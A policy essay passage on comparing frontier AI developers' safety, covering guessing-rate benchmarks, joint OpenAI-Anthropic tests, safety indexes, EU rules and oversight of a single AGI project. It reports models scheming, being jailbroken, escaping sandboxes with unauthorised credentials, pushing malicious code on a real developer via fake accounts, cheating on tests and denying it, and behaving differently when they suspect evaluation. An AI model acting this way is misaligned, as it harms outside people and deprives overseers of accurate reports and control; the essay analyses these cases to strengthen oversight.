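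In 1959 Congress let TVA raise its own money by selling bonds, but barred it from expanding much beyond the area it already served. A 1992 law protected it from competition within that area, since TVA doesn't have to carry rival producers' electricity over its lines to customers there. It now supplies about 10 million people through local distributors, and its own board sets its prices, with no state commission to review them.

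Private utilities outside the boundary have become the comparators for TVA. Memphis, its largest customer, spent several years studying whether it could buy power more cheaply elsewhere and asked other suppliers for bids. In 2022 it decided to stay with TVA, but it kept its existing contract, which it could leave on five years' notice, rather than sign the twenty-year contract TVA preferred.

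## How frontier AI developers are compared today

Most countries have one electricity transmission company, but there are several frontier AI developers, the organisations that train the most capable AI models. These developers sell to the same customers, who want to know which model is best, so outside testers compare new models within days of their release. The tests mostly measure what the models can do. Safety comparisons are fewer and rougher, but they already provide some of the evidence that a water regulator gets from comparing neighbouring companies, such as evidence that a target is achievable.

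### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often language models make up an answer to a factual question instead of admitting they don't know it. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the guessing rate as wrong answers divided by all the questions the model didn't get right, including those it declined or answered only partly. A model that gets 60 questions right, gets 30 wrong and declines 10 has a guessing rate of 30/40, or 75 per cent.

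In October 2026 the rate was 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 per cent for its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 per cent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59 per cent for OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra. Without Google's models, a rate of 50 per cent would have looked normal. The test had 6,000 questions when Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced it, enough to measure a rate near 50 per cent to within a point or two. The firm has since dropped the questions that had become too easy, but luck still can't explain the gap, because Google's models are at least 39 points below the others.

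Google's result is harder to interpret as evidence about the other developers. The table converts the published October figures into results per 100 questions and includes Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had the most correct answers at the time.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
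| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 18 | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% |

Opus 5.5 gives 17 more right answers than Argon and 15 more wrong ones. If Argon attempted 32 of the questions it now declines and got 17 right, its results would match Opus's. The two models may therefore have about the same knowledge and differ only in their confidence threshold for answering. Argon's results show that a capable model can avoid nearly all guessing, but they don't show that Anthropic could do the same with its models without getting fewer right answers.

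Carbon gives 7 fewer right answers than Opus and 12 fewer wrong ones, so the extra answers from Opus are right only a little more than a third of the time. Carbon is therefore the better source of facts for anyone who minds a wrong answer as much as they value a right one. But a developer might have reasons to accept more guessing. Artificial Analysis points out that attempts that might fail are useful in other work, such as writing new software, and a model that learns to try everything there may also guess more on factual questions.

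The rate also depends on the questions asked. On the older, easier set, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports a guessing rate of 15 per cent for Argon and 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Changing the questions cut Argon's rate by 11 points but barely affected Astra's. Under a regulatory limit of 10 per cent, Argon would have failed in September and passed in October.

OpenAI looks better when compared with its own past. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the guessing rate had fallen from 92 per cent for OpenAI's previous model to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, while the share of right answers had risen by 4 points. If OpenAI were the only developer, this would look like excellent progress, and nobody outside could easily tell that 15 per cent was possible. But Google's example didn't lead OpenAI to improve further, at least at first. GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven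 weeks after Argon and had a higher guessing rate than GPT-6 Astra, although seven weeks is little time to change a model's training.

This did little harm to OpenAI's ranking. GPT-6.2 Astra came second in Artificial Analysis's overall index, 5 points above its predecessor. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, reports that right answers on this test make up 10 per cent of the index and avoiding guesses makes up 5. If Astra had matched Carbon's 11 per cent without losing any right answers, it would have gained about 2.4 points. That incentive is real but small compared with the 25 per cent weight on coding.

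### Two rivals test each other

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results together that August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies switched off some safeguards outside the models, such as filters, that would have interfered with the tests.

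In OpenAI's tests, which covered four areas, the Claude models were as good as o3, or slightly better, at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They did less well against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. On factual questions without web access, they refused up to 70 per cent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini usually answered and made more mistakes. On one of the two factual tests, the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and the Claude models, which again suggests that the models differ more in their thresholds for answering than in their knowledge. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra guessed equally often in October 2026, so the companies' positions may have changed, but the tests are different and the comparison is loose.

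The fourth area was scheming, meaning that a model acts against its instructions and hides it. OpenAI ran 13 scenarios 100 times each. In one, the model gets an impossible programming task, and the test checks whether it claims to have finished. The two companies' models did about equally well overall. Each company had both a model that schemed rarely and one that schemed often, so a customer or regulator would learn more by comparing models than by comparing companies.

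Anthropic's tests covered sycophancy, sabotage, self-preservation and help with misuse. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), none of the models seemed seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 was the most robust, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with dangerous requests, such as those for instructions on making drugs.

OpenAI warned against treating the results as an exact comparison. It had built almost all the scheming scenarios to catch its own smaller models, so they may have missed weaknesses peculiar to Claude. OpenAI's models also accept a kind of standing instruction that Claude models don't. OpenAI left that instruction out of one test to keep it fair, which lowered its own models' scores. With the instruction, GPT-4.1 scored above 0.75 out of 1 and o3 above 0.98. A regulator would face the same choice between testing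 models under identical conditions and testing them as customers use them. In one jailbreak test, the automatic grader made mistakes, and after OpenAI allowed for them, Claude did as well as o3. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* quotes Anthropic's researchers, who called the science of such tests "new and far from mature".

The most useful results may be those where two good models failed differently. In one test, the model had to tutor a student in mathematics without giving away the answer. Anthropic's Sonnet 4 resisted appeals to authority or pity, such as a message from a "program director", but often believed a user who said the rules had changed. OpenAI's o3 did the reverse. Either company could have tested its own model for months without thinking to try the approach that worked. Similarly, a reviewer from Britain found the error that Sandia's own weapons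 reviewers had missed. OpenAI said that Anthropic had tried situations outside OpenAI's usual tests, including whistleblowing. However, OpenAI was already working on most of the weaknesses Anthropic found.

The joint tests depended on goodwill between competitors. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access shortly afterward in a dispute over terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, a digest of Techzine's article. Anthropic said at the time that it would still allow access for safety testing. The results came too late to affect the launch of the models, and OpenAI had already released GPT-5 by the time the companies published them. An overseer with legal powers could order such tests before the release of every new model.

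### Grades for safety practice

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks, publishes the best-known ranking of developers on safety, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), about twice a year. The summer 2026 edition covers nine companies. Staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers, and five of the companies answered a survey. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area from A+ to F, and the institute averaged their grades.

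| Company | Grade | Score out of 4.3 | Grade in winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | not included |

The experts graded the companies against absolute standards, so the Index can reveal slack that all the companies share. There seems to be a lot of it. The best company got a C+, and none got more than a D+ for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from highly advanced AI.

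The order of the companies is less reliable than the overall verdict. Z.ai's score is only 0.01 above Alibaba's. If the six areas count equally, one expert raising one grade by one step, such as from D to D+, would add about 0.007 to a company's score, so two such changes could reverse their order. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, and readers can't see how far the experts disagreed.

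The Index also partly measures how much a company discloses, because the experts can give little credit to a company that publishes little. Anthropic leads five of the six areas, which the institute attributes in part to the company's openness. Two of the ten indicators on information sharing are harder to defend. One is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and the other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute had organised. A company could reasonably decline to endorse the statement for reasons unrelated to its safety.

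eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely any model performs in use, because they combine technical work with governance and transparency. Google DeepMind objected to the summer 2025 edition on the ground that it left out much of the company's safety work. That may be true, but it is also what any company with a mediocre grade would say, and the company can fix the problem by publishing more.

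The Index works like the Dutch study's "regulation by embarrassment", and its effect is hard to detect. Meta rose from sixth to fourth after publishing a fuller safety framework, which sets out the dangers a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Four other companies also published or updated their frameworks, but approaching American and European legal deadlines probably explain this better than the Index does. xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and the experts saw no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

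### Peers in the European rules

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model meets this test if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Comparison with other models therefore helps determine which developers have the extra duties, but not how well they must carry them out.

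OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the EU's voluntary code of practice of July 2025, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The code normally requires outside evaluators to test a model for each serious risk. A developer can skip these tests if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The developer must expect no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on quick tests of the relevant dangerous abilities, and the developer must know of no difference in design or safeguards that would raise the risk.

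A developer can use a rival's model as the reference only if it knows enough about that model's design, abilities and safeguards. Under the code, developers are presumed to know this only about their own models. Few companies know that much about a competitor's model unless its weights, the numbers that make it work, are public. In practice, the clause mostly lets developers compare a new model with their own previous one.

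This makes sense for a minor update, where a second full round of outside tests would reveal little. But the next model will probably share any flaw that the first assessment missed. Models that were on the market before the code was published can also serve as references, provided there is no reason to think their risks are unacceptable. EPA did something similar when it made the magnesium plant's existing controls the legal minimum.

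Rivals matter more to the code's general standard. In many places the code calls for "state of the art" methods, meaning methods that go beyond best practice, and it defines best practice as what the developers of such models accept as best. If one company adopts a better way to test for cyberattack skills and others accept it, the rest have to go beyond it. If there were only one developer, the definition would mean much less, because that developer alone would determine what counts as best practice.

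### When a rival releases without safeguards

Several developers also describe in their safety frameworks when a rival's actions might lead them to do less. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

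Google DeepMind said in its framework that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic said in a footnote to its 2024 policy that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, and that it would then acknowledge the risk and press the American government to regulate. Meta's 2025 framework included a comparison in its test of whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a danger that other tools already made possible counted for less.

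These clauses rest on an argument about marginal risk. Suppose 100 people want to misuse AI, three developers each block 90 per cent of attempts, and a fourth releases an equally capable model that blocks nothing. If 80 of the 100 switch to the fourth model, the three careful developers are left with about 7 each and each stops about 6, so 82 of the 100 succeed. If one careful developer drops its safeguards, only about 6 more succeed, and it may reasonably ask whether preventing them is worth losing customers to the fourth. But the other two can reason the same way, and if all three drop their safeguards, all 100 succeed.

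A rival-release clause lets a developer loosen its safeguards when a rival releases a risky model without comparable ones. This ties the standard to the least careful developer, whereas the Clean Air Act's floor is based on the cleanest plants in an industry. A developer could also invoke the clause by mistake, because outsiders can't see all of a rival's safeguards. OpenAI's promise to first confirm that the risk has changed should help, although OpenAI itself would be the judge.

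The AI Safety Index's experts think the clauses have already done damage. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold, in some cases by adding conditions that depend on competitors. The experts wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board" and asked Anthropic to reverse the change it made in the 2026 version of its policy. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

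The companies make a serious argument that if the most careful developer stops alone, a less careful one will take the lead and the world may be no safer. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all said in 2026 that they would support a slowdown or pause. But the institute noted in July that the offers applied only if well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopped together on terms that everyone could verify, and that nobody had committed to go first. So far, comparison with rivals seems to lower safety standards more than it raises them, because a developer can save money by copying a less careful rival and loses little by ignoring a more careful one.

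### Who pays for a bad comparison

A regulator could turn a published ranking into yardstick competition by making money depend on the comparison. Suppose it charged each developer $1 million for every point by which its guessing rate exceeded the average of its peers, and paid the same amount for every point below. With GPT-6.2 Astra at 59 per cent, Claude Opus 5.5 at 50 and Gemini 4 Carbon at 11, OpenAI would pay $28.5 million, Anthropic would pay $15 million and Google would receive $43.5 million. The payments cancel out, as they do in Shleifer's model, and every developer would gain from guessing less, whatever the others did.

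Under this scheme, a model that refused every question would have a guessing rate of zero, so the regulator would also have to count right answers, just as Medicare had to watch for hospitals that saved money by sending patients home early. Three companies are also few enough to collude, as the students in Dijkstra's experiment often did.

No regulator appears to use anything like yardstick competition for AI developers. From August 2026 the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but only for breaking the AI Act's rules, not for doing worse than a competitor. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department cited national security when it ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5, days after the model's release. Similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. Both sets of restrictions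 were based on what the models could do, and neither company could have avoided them by ranking higher than the other.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires each large developer to publish and follow its own safety framework, and a developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. This gives the rival-release clauses legal weight. If a framework allows a developer to lower its safeguards because a competitor did, a developer that does so is arguably still following its framework.

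Lawsuits are the most likely way for a developer to lose money because it compares poorly with its competitors. The institute describes a growing number of wrongful-death lawsuits against companies including OpenAI and Google, whose chatbots allegedly encouraged people to harm themselves. In a negligence case, a lawyer can ask why one company's chatbot lacked a protection that its competitors' had. Under Learned Hand's ruling on the tugs without radios, the company could be liable even if its competitors lacked the protection too, but the family's lawyer could make the case much more easily if one of them had it.

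## What a sole frontier AI developer could be measured against

A lawyer can point to a competitor's safeguards only while the developer has competitors. Some proposals for governing AI would leave the developer with none. The philosopher William MacAskill set out one of the more concrete proposals in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026). He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people at any level of expertise.

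Under his plan, nine democracies would found an international organisation to develop AGI. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, and the other founders would include Britain, Japan, Germany and the Netherlands. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, which the draft treaty does by requiring the organisation's approval for any training run above 10²⁷ calculations. That is 100 times the level at which the European Union presumes a model is among the most advanced. Non-members would have to accept the same limit or lose their trade in AI products.

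The organisation would contract out development to "one or more companies", such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The overseers could compare contractors only if at least two were training models for the same purpose. The draft treaty makes the choice of contractor a major decision that needs two-thirds of the votes, but it sets no minimum number of contractors.

MacAskill modelled the plan on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite network, and Intelsat had comparators. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AI Governance* (2025) describes how companies competed to build its satellites. Member countries' firms won contracts in proportion to their country's investment only if their price and quality were competitive. Intelsat had a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for over a decade, until regional satellite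 systems and fibre-optic cables forced it to lower its prices in rich countries. Its rules barred it from charging different prices in different places, so poorer countries paid less too, though many had no other supplier. This comes close to yardstick competition, because the price in monopoly markets followed the price in competitive ones. But Intelsat's prices fell because some customers could switch to other suppliers, which a comparison alone doesn't let them do.

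### An argument with three premises

The case that a single contractor would weaken oversight rests on three premises:

1. Overseers learn things from a developer's peers that they can't learn from the developer directly.
2. A sole developer has no peers.
3. No stand-in supplies the same information.

If all three are true, a sole developer's overseers know less than they otherwise would, and their oversight is weaker in at least that respect.

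An incident in July 2026 supports the first premise up to a point. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had left the model's internet access on, as it usually did at the time, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its public models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

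AISI could tell from Mythos 5 alone that this behaviour was wrong, but it needed other models to find out how far the fault was Anthropic's. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the exercise as a simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The fault was especially marked in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

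The water regulator had the same problem with the £10 increase in costs. Part of the fault seems to come from how all developers now train models, and part is specific to Anthropic. With only Mythos 5 to test, AISI couldn't have told the two parts apart. They need different remedies, because Anthropic can correct a fault in its own training by copying a better-behaved rival, but a fault that every developer shares calls for new research.

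*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) describes another set of AISI's tests, in which all five frontier models cheated on cybersecurity tasks and most did not admit it when asked. A regulator who only ranked the models would have rewarded the one that cheated least. AISI could call it cheating because the tasks had rules, which can be applied just as well to a single model. The first premise therefore holds for questions about what developers could achieve and who is to blame for a fault, but overseers can find out that a model behaves dangerously without comparing it with others.

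Rivals can also notice problems that a regulator can't. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue that competing developers have the technical skill to recognise malpractice and a commercial reason to expose it. They study each other's systems, publish safety research to look more responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference. With a single project, fewer outsiders could do any of this. Hadshar and Davidson think it would be easier, for example, for an insider to give a model a secret loyalty to one person or group undetected.

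MacAskill's design makes this loss worse in one way, because the governments that supervise the project would also own shares in it and take part of its profits. Ofwat never had a stake in the water companies. Under the design, leaders of every founding member could shut down the data centres, and each member would hold only a part of the encrypted model. These checks protect the members from one another, but they wouldn't help a member discover a fault in a model that all of them would prefer not to hear about.

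### One contractor or two

Whether the second premise is true depends on the contract, but a second contractor at the frontier would be expensive. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue, and wants the project to train at 3 or 10 times the scale companies would otherwise reach. Two full-sized runs would double the bill, while two half-sized runs would give up part of the lead that is the reason for pooling the money. A government that has just agreed to spend $1 trillion will probably not pay for a second run for comparison, even if the treaty permits it.

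A cheaper version would have two contractors start from the same model. Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of data, then give it further training, including safety training, to shape how it behaves. If the contractors did the second stage separately, overseers could see whose methods produced less guessing or fewer attacks on outsiders, while paying for the expensive first stage only once. Comparing them wouldn't reveal flaws from the first stage, because both models would inherit them.

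### Six stand-ins

Much therefore depends on the third premise. The table rates six possible substitutes on the same three tests used for the comparators that utility regulators borrowed. Independence again means the developer can't influence the results.

| Stand-in | Similar conditions | Independence | Verifiable data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's earlier models | Good for small steps, poor after a big jump | None | Good if outside testers can still use the old models |
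| Trailing and open-weight developers | Fair, and worse as the gap widens | Good, although the project sets their size limit | Very good for open-weight models |
| Foreign projects | Good if they are near the frontier | Very good | Poor, unless they release their models |
| Parallel teams inside the project | Very good | Partial, since they share managers and often code | Good for overseers with access |
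| Human professionals doing the same work | Good for single tasks, poor for speed and scale | Good | Good, but expensive to collect |
| Fixed risk limits | Not needed | Good if outsiders set them | Poor for rare disasters |

### The developer's earlier models

Earlier models are the easiest comparators to find. Anthropic tests its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and counts how often they use login credentials or files from outside it. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported the newest model's improvement that November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the rates as 3.1 per cent of scenarios for Mythos 5.2 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5. These results showed that Mythos 5 had a serious problem,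 without any comparison to a rival's model.

The size of the improvement depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model, scored 3.3 per cent, so Mythos 5.2 is 36 points better than Mythos 5 but only 0.2 points better than Opus 5.5. If a regulator required each model to be no worse than the one before it, a model that broke out in 38 per cent of scenarios could have followed Mythos 5. The regulator could use the best earlier result instead, but then every good result would make the developer's next target harder, which is the ratchet effect. The developer's own record also can't show whether 3.1 per cent is low, whereas a second developer's rate of 0.1 per cent would show that it isn't.

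Earlier models are also a weak guide when the new one is very different. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests part of its safety argument on the company's experience with previous models, which suggests that current ones are unlikely to have severe hidden faults. The report lists as one limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A project that trained at 10 times the usual scale would be taking a larger step than most of those in the record it relied on.

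Outside testers also compare new models with their predecessors. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, judged Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results. (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards so that Anthropic can offer it to everybody.) METR based this judgment partly on a questionnaire and an interview with Anthropic's researchers, and Anthropic could review and edit the published summary before METR signed it off. METR can at least check what Anthropic tells it against its experience of testing other companies' models, but after ten years of a single project, its staff would have no recent experience of that kind.

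### When the model suspects a test

Scores may also improve because models have learned to recognise tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, in 96 per cent of cases. A good score on such a test does not show whether the model is well behaved or only thinks it is being watched. Anthropic and AISI both found that Anthropic's newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in versions of the hacking exercise, but according to XenoSpectrum they disagreed over whether better training or awareness of the test explained the improvement.

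Anthropic tries to measure this awareness from inside the model. Its researchers use tools that read some of a model's internal states, and a second model scores each test transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test appears to have influenced something the model chose to do. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports the share of transcripts that reached this level:

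| Model | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes behaviour, in either direction. The objection is fair. A model might become more careful when it suspects a test, or it might decide that nobody real can be hurt and become less careful, as Mythos 5 seems to have done in the hacking exercise.

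Comparison with rivals' models would help only a little in judging whether a model behaves well because it suspects a test. If a rival's model rarely suspected a test and still behaved as well as Mythos 5.2, that would be some evidence that good behaviour doesn't depend on suspicion. But if every capable model recognises tests, comparing their scores hides the problem, because comparison filters out shocks common to all of them.

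### Developers behind the frontier and abroad

The ban on frontier training would still allow smaller models. Some of their developers release the weights, so anyone can download the model and repeat a test on it. This makes their test results easier to check than those of any other substitute benchmark. A trailing model can also show what is feasible. Leading models already differ in how often they guess when they don't know the answer. If a university's model answers "I don't know" where the project's model guesses, the project can't claim that this kind of honesty is impossible.

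The project could still reply that the small model behaves well only because it can't do much. For example, a model will pass a sandbox test if it doesn't know how to break out. The comparison is most convincing when small models develop a fault as they grow, and the overseers should then look for the same fault in the large one.

This stand-in would get worse over time. If the limit for outsiders stayed at 10²⁷ calculations while the project went to 10²⁸ and then 10²⁹, the project's models would have used 10 and then 100 times as much computing as the largest outside model. MacAskill's draft treaty lets the organisation change the limit as it learns more, so the body that runs the project would also decide how good its comparators may become.

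*Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, an essay from July 2026, argues for a stronger outside developer: a research commons with frontier-scale computing, where universities, companies and public funders would work in the open. It describes safety as "error correction" by many people rather than secrecy. The commons would be a public yardstick, as the Tennessee Valley Authority was for private electricity companies. The essay acknowledges that it wouldn't match the budgets of the largest companies, but expects scarcity to push its researchers towards methods that the rich laboratories overlook. Different methods would make it a more useful comparator. But the commons would need an exemption from the treaty to use that much computing, and openly releasing models of that size would be the proliferation that the treaty is meant to prevent.

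Foreign projects might be much closer in size. MacAskill invites China to join but plans for it to stay out. If it did, Chinese developers would be the only others near the frontier. Overseers could test any models those developers released, but would otherwise depend on intelligence reports, which are more useful for estimating how far along a rival is than how carefully it works. They would have less to go on than the Dutch grid company, which couldn't check the foreign companies' figures but belonged to the same study.

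Intelligence about rivals can also make a project less careful. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's lack of caution largely on wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress. A project that hears a foreign rival is ahead may cut back its safety tests, whereas yardstick competition assumes that a firm will work harder when a peer does well.

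### Teams inside the project

Parallel teams are the closest substitute for the lost peers. They work on the same problem at the same time and scale, and overseers can see everything both teams do. The two American nuclear weapons laboratories worked this way for decades, and repeatedly found each other's mistakes because they used different computer codes and were told to take different approaches.

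MacAskill's draft doesn't protect that kind of difference. The organisation would own all the contractors' work, including the models, and could order each contractor to adopt the other's methods whenever those seemed better. That would speed up development, but the contractors would gradually become too similar to compare usefully. Hadshar and Davidson also point out that teams within a single project may still race each other. If the reward for the better model is the next contract, the teams have the same reason to neglect safety as rival companies have now. Overseers would have to make the reward depend on safety results as well, and would face the difficulties that Medicare had with quality.

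### Human professionals

A sole developer could measure its models against people, who already do much of the work that models are trained to do and don't change much from year to year. Anthropic does this to assess the risk that AI will take over AI research. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 judged this risk low because the model remained well below the company's own researchers and engineers. Tests of whether models could help with dangerous biology also use people for comparison. For Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that experts would need 15 working days to reproduce the work of teams that had used the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5, according to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

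People could also provide a standard for conduct. To judge whether 3.1 per cent is high, a tester could give experienced human contractors the same tasks in the same weakened sandbox and count how many use credentials they shouldn't. The project couldn't influence the result, and an outsider could repeat the experiment. Few clients would keep a security consultant who went beyond the agreed scope in one job out of 30, though more consultants might do so in a scenario designed to tempt them than their clients expect.

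A human rate of misconduct may be far too high for a model. One careless consultant does limited damage, but a developer runs many copies of the same model, and they all share its faults. Humans will also stop being a useful measure of ability, though the human standard of conduct would still apply. AGI, as MacAskill defines it, beats people at every level of expertise, so the project's managers could no longer cite a gap between its models and its researchers as a reason for calm.

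### Zero accidents in n years

The last substitute is an absolute standard, a level of risk that no model may exceed. Regulators of other dangerous industries use such limits. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the American nuclear regulator, which requires each reactor design to have an expected frequency of large core meltdowns below 1 in 10,000 years.

A limit like this can't be confirmed by waiting. Suppose a disaster has probability p in each year, and the years are independent. The chance of n years without one is

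(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If p is high, a long clean record is unlikely. The usual convention is to reject any value of p that would have given the observed record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest value that survives satisfies e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn is the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. Therefore

p < 3/n

Ten years without an incident show only that the risk is probably below 30 per cent a year. An overseer needs about 30,000 such years to show that it is below 1 in 10,000.

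Overseers of a sole developer lose almost nothing here by having no peers to compare it with, because nobody can measure the rate of a very rare disaster by counting, however many firms there are. Five developers with equally safe methods would need 6,000 years to accumulate 30,000 disaster-free years between them.

The rule is more useful for frequent, smaller failures. If AISI's 43 runs had all been clean, it could have concluded only that Mythos 5 misbehaved in fewer than about 7 per cent of such runs. With 1,000 clean runs, the bound would be 0.3 per cent. But the rule assumes that the tests resemble real use. If a model suspects a test in 96 per cent of runs, only about 40 of the 1,000 show how it acts when it doesn't, and the bound for that case is 3/40, or 7.5 per cent. This is the most cautious reading, since a model that considers that it may be in a test may behave no differently.

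Nuclear engineers don't have 30,000 years of operating data, so they calculate a reactor's risk from the failure rates of its parts. An AI overseer could try the same. Suppose a model makes one dangerous attempt a year, and each of two safeguards misses one attempt in 100. If the misses are unrelated, an attempt gets past both on average once in 10,000 years. Testers could support each safeguard's rate with 300 trials without a miss, since 3/300 is 1 in 100.

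The calculation doesn't hold if the safeguards share a weakness. If one in ten of each safeguard's misses comes from a common cause, both fail together about once in 925 years, more than ten times as often as the limit allows. A shared weakness is likely at a sole developer because, as AISI explains, developers typically use one frontier model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning. A company with rivals can buy a monitor from one of them, but a sole developer would use its own model, with the same training and perhaps the same blind spots. Anthropic's risk report already includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of Claude. An older open-weight model would be a weaker but more independent monitor.

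Someone also has to choose the limit and define what counts as crossing it. Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic for gathering a lot of data about each new model and then deciding by feel whether it has crossed a threshold. He agrees with most of the decisions, but wants to know in advance what result would have led to a different one. He rejects Anthropic's conclusion about automated research, because METR had estimated a few days earlier that AI was making Anthropic's research about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly 3 times. Rivals with different thresholds at least show that a stricter one is workable. A sole developer that sets its own threshold can move it, and outsiders will have no other company's policy to compare the change with.

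### Safeguards for a centralised project

Hastings-Woodhouse asks what would make centralised AI development safer if the American government did it, without taking a position on whether centralising is wise. She draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance to propose seven features. Most of them would improve oversight but give the overseers nothing to compare the project with.

| Proposed feature | Yardstick it would create |
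|---|---|
| Reports to leadership at fixed intervals, after each large increase in computing, and when dangerous abilities appear | The project's own past |
| Thresholds beyond which training must stop | An absolute standard, once someone has set the levels |
| A board of technical experts with legal power to block training | None |
| An audit team, and a separate team that estimates the risk at each stage | The project's own past forecasts |
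| A division that tracks foreign AI projects | Foreign projects, mainly on capability |
| Research on verifying international agreements | None directly, but it would make foreign data easier to trust |
| A plan for AI-run research, with a cap on how far it may speed up the work | The pace of human researchers |

The risk estimates could become a more useful yardstick if the team publishes a probability for each bad outcome before every stage. Overseers can then check how often outcomes to which it gave a 10 per cent chance occurred. They can't do this for catastrophes, because of the 3/n rule, but they can for smaller failures such as a sandbox escape. If the team is badly wrong about those, overseers should put little trust in its estimates for catastrophes. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that there is no established method yet for forecasting AI catastrophes.

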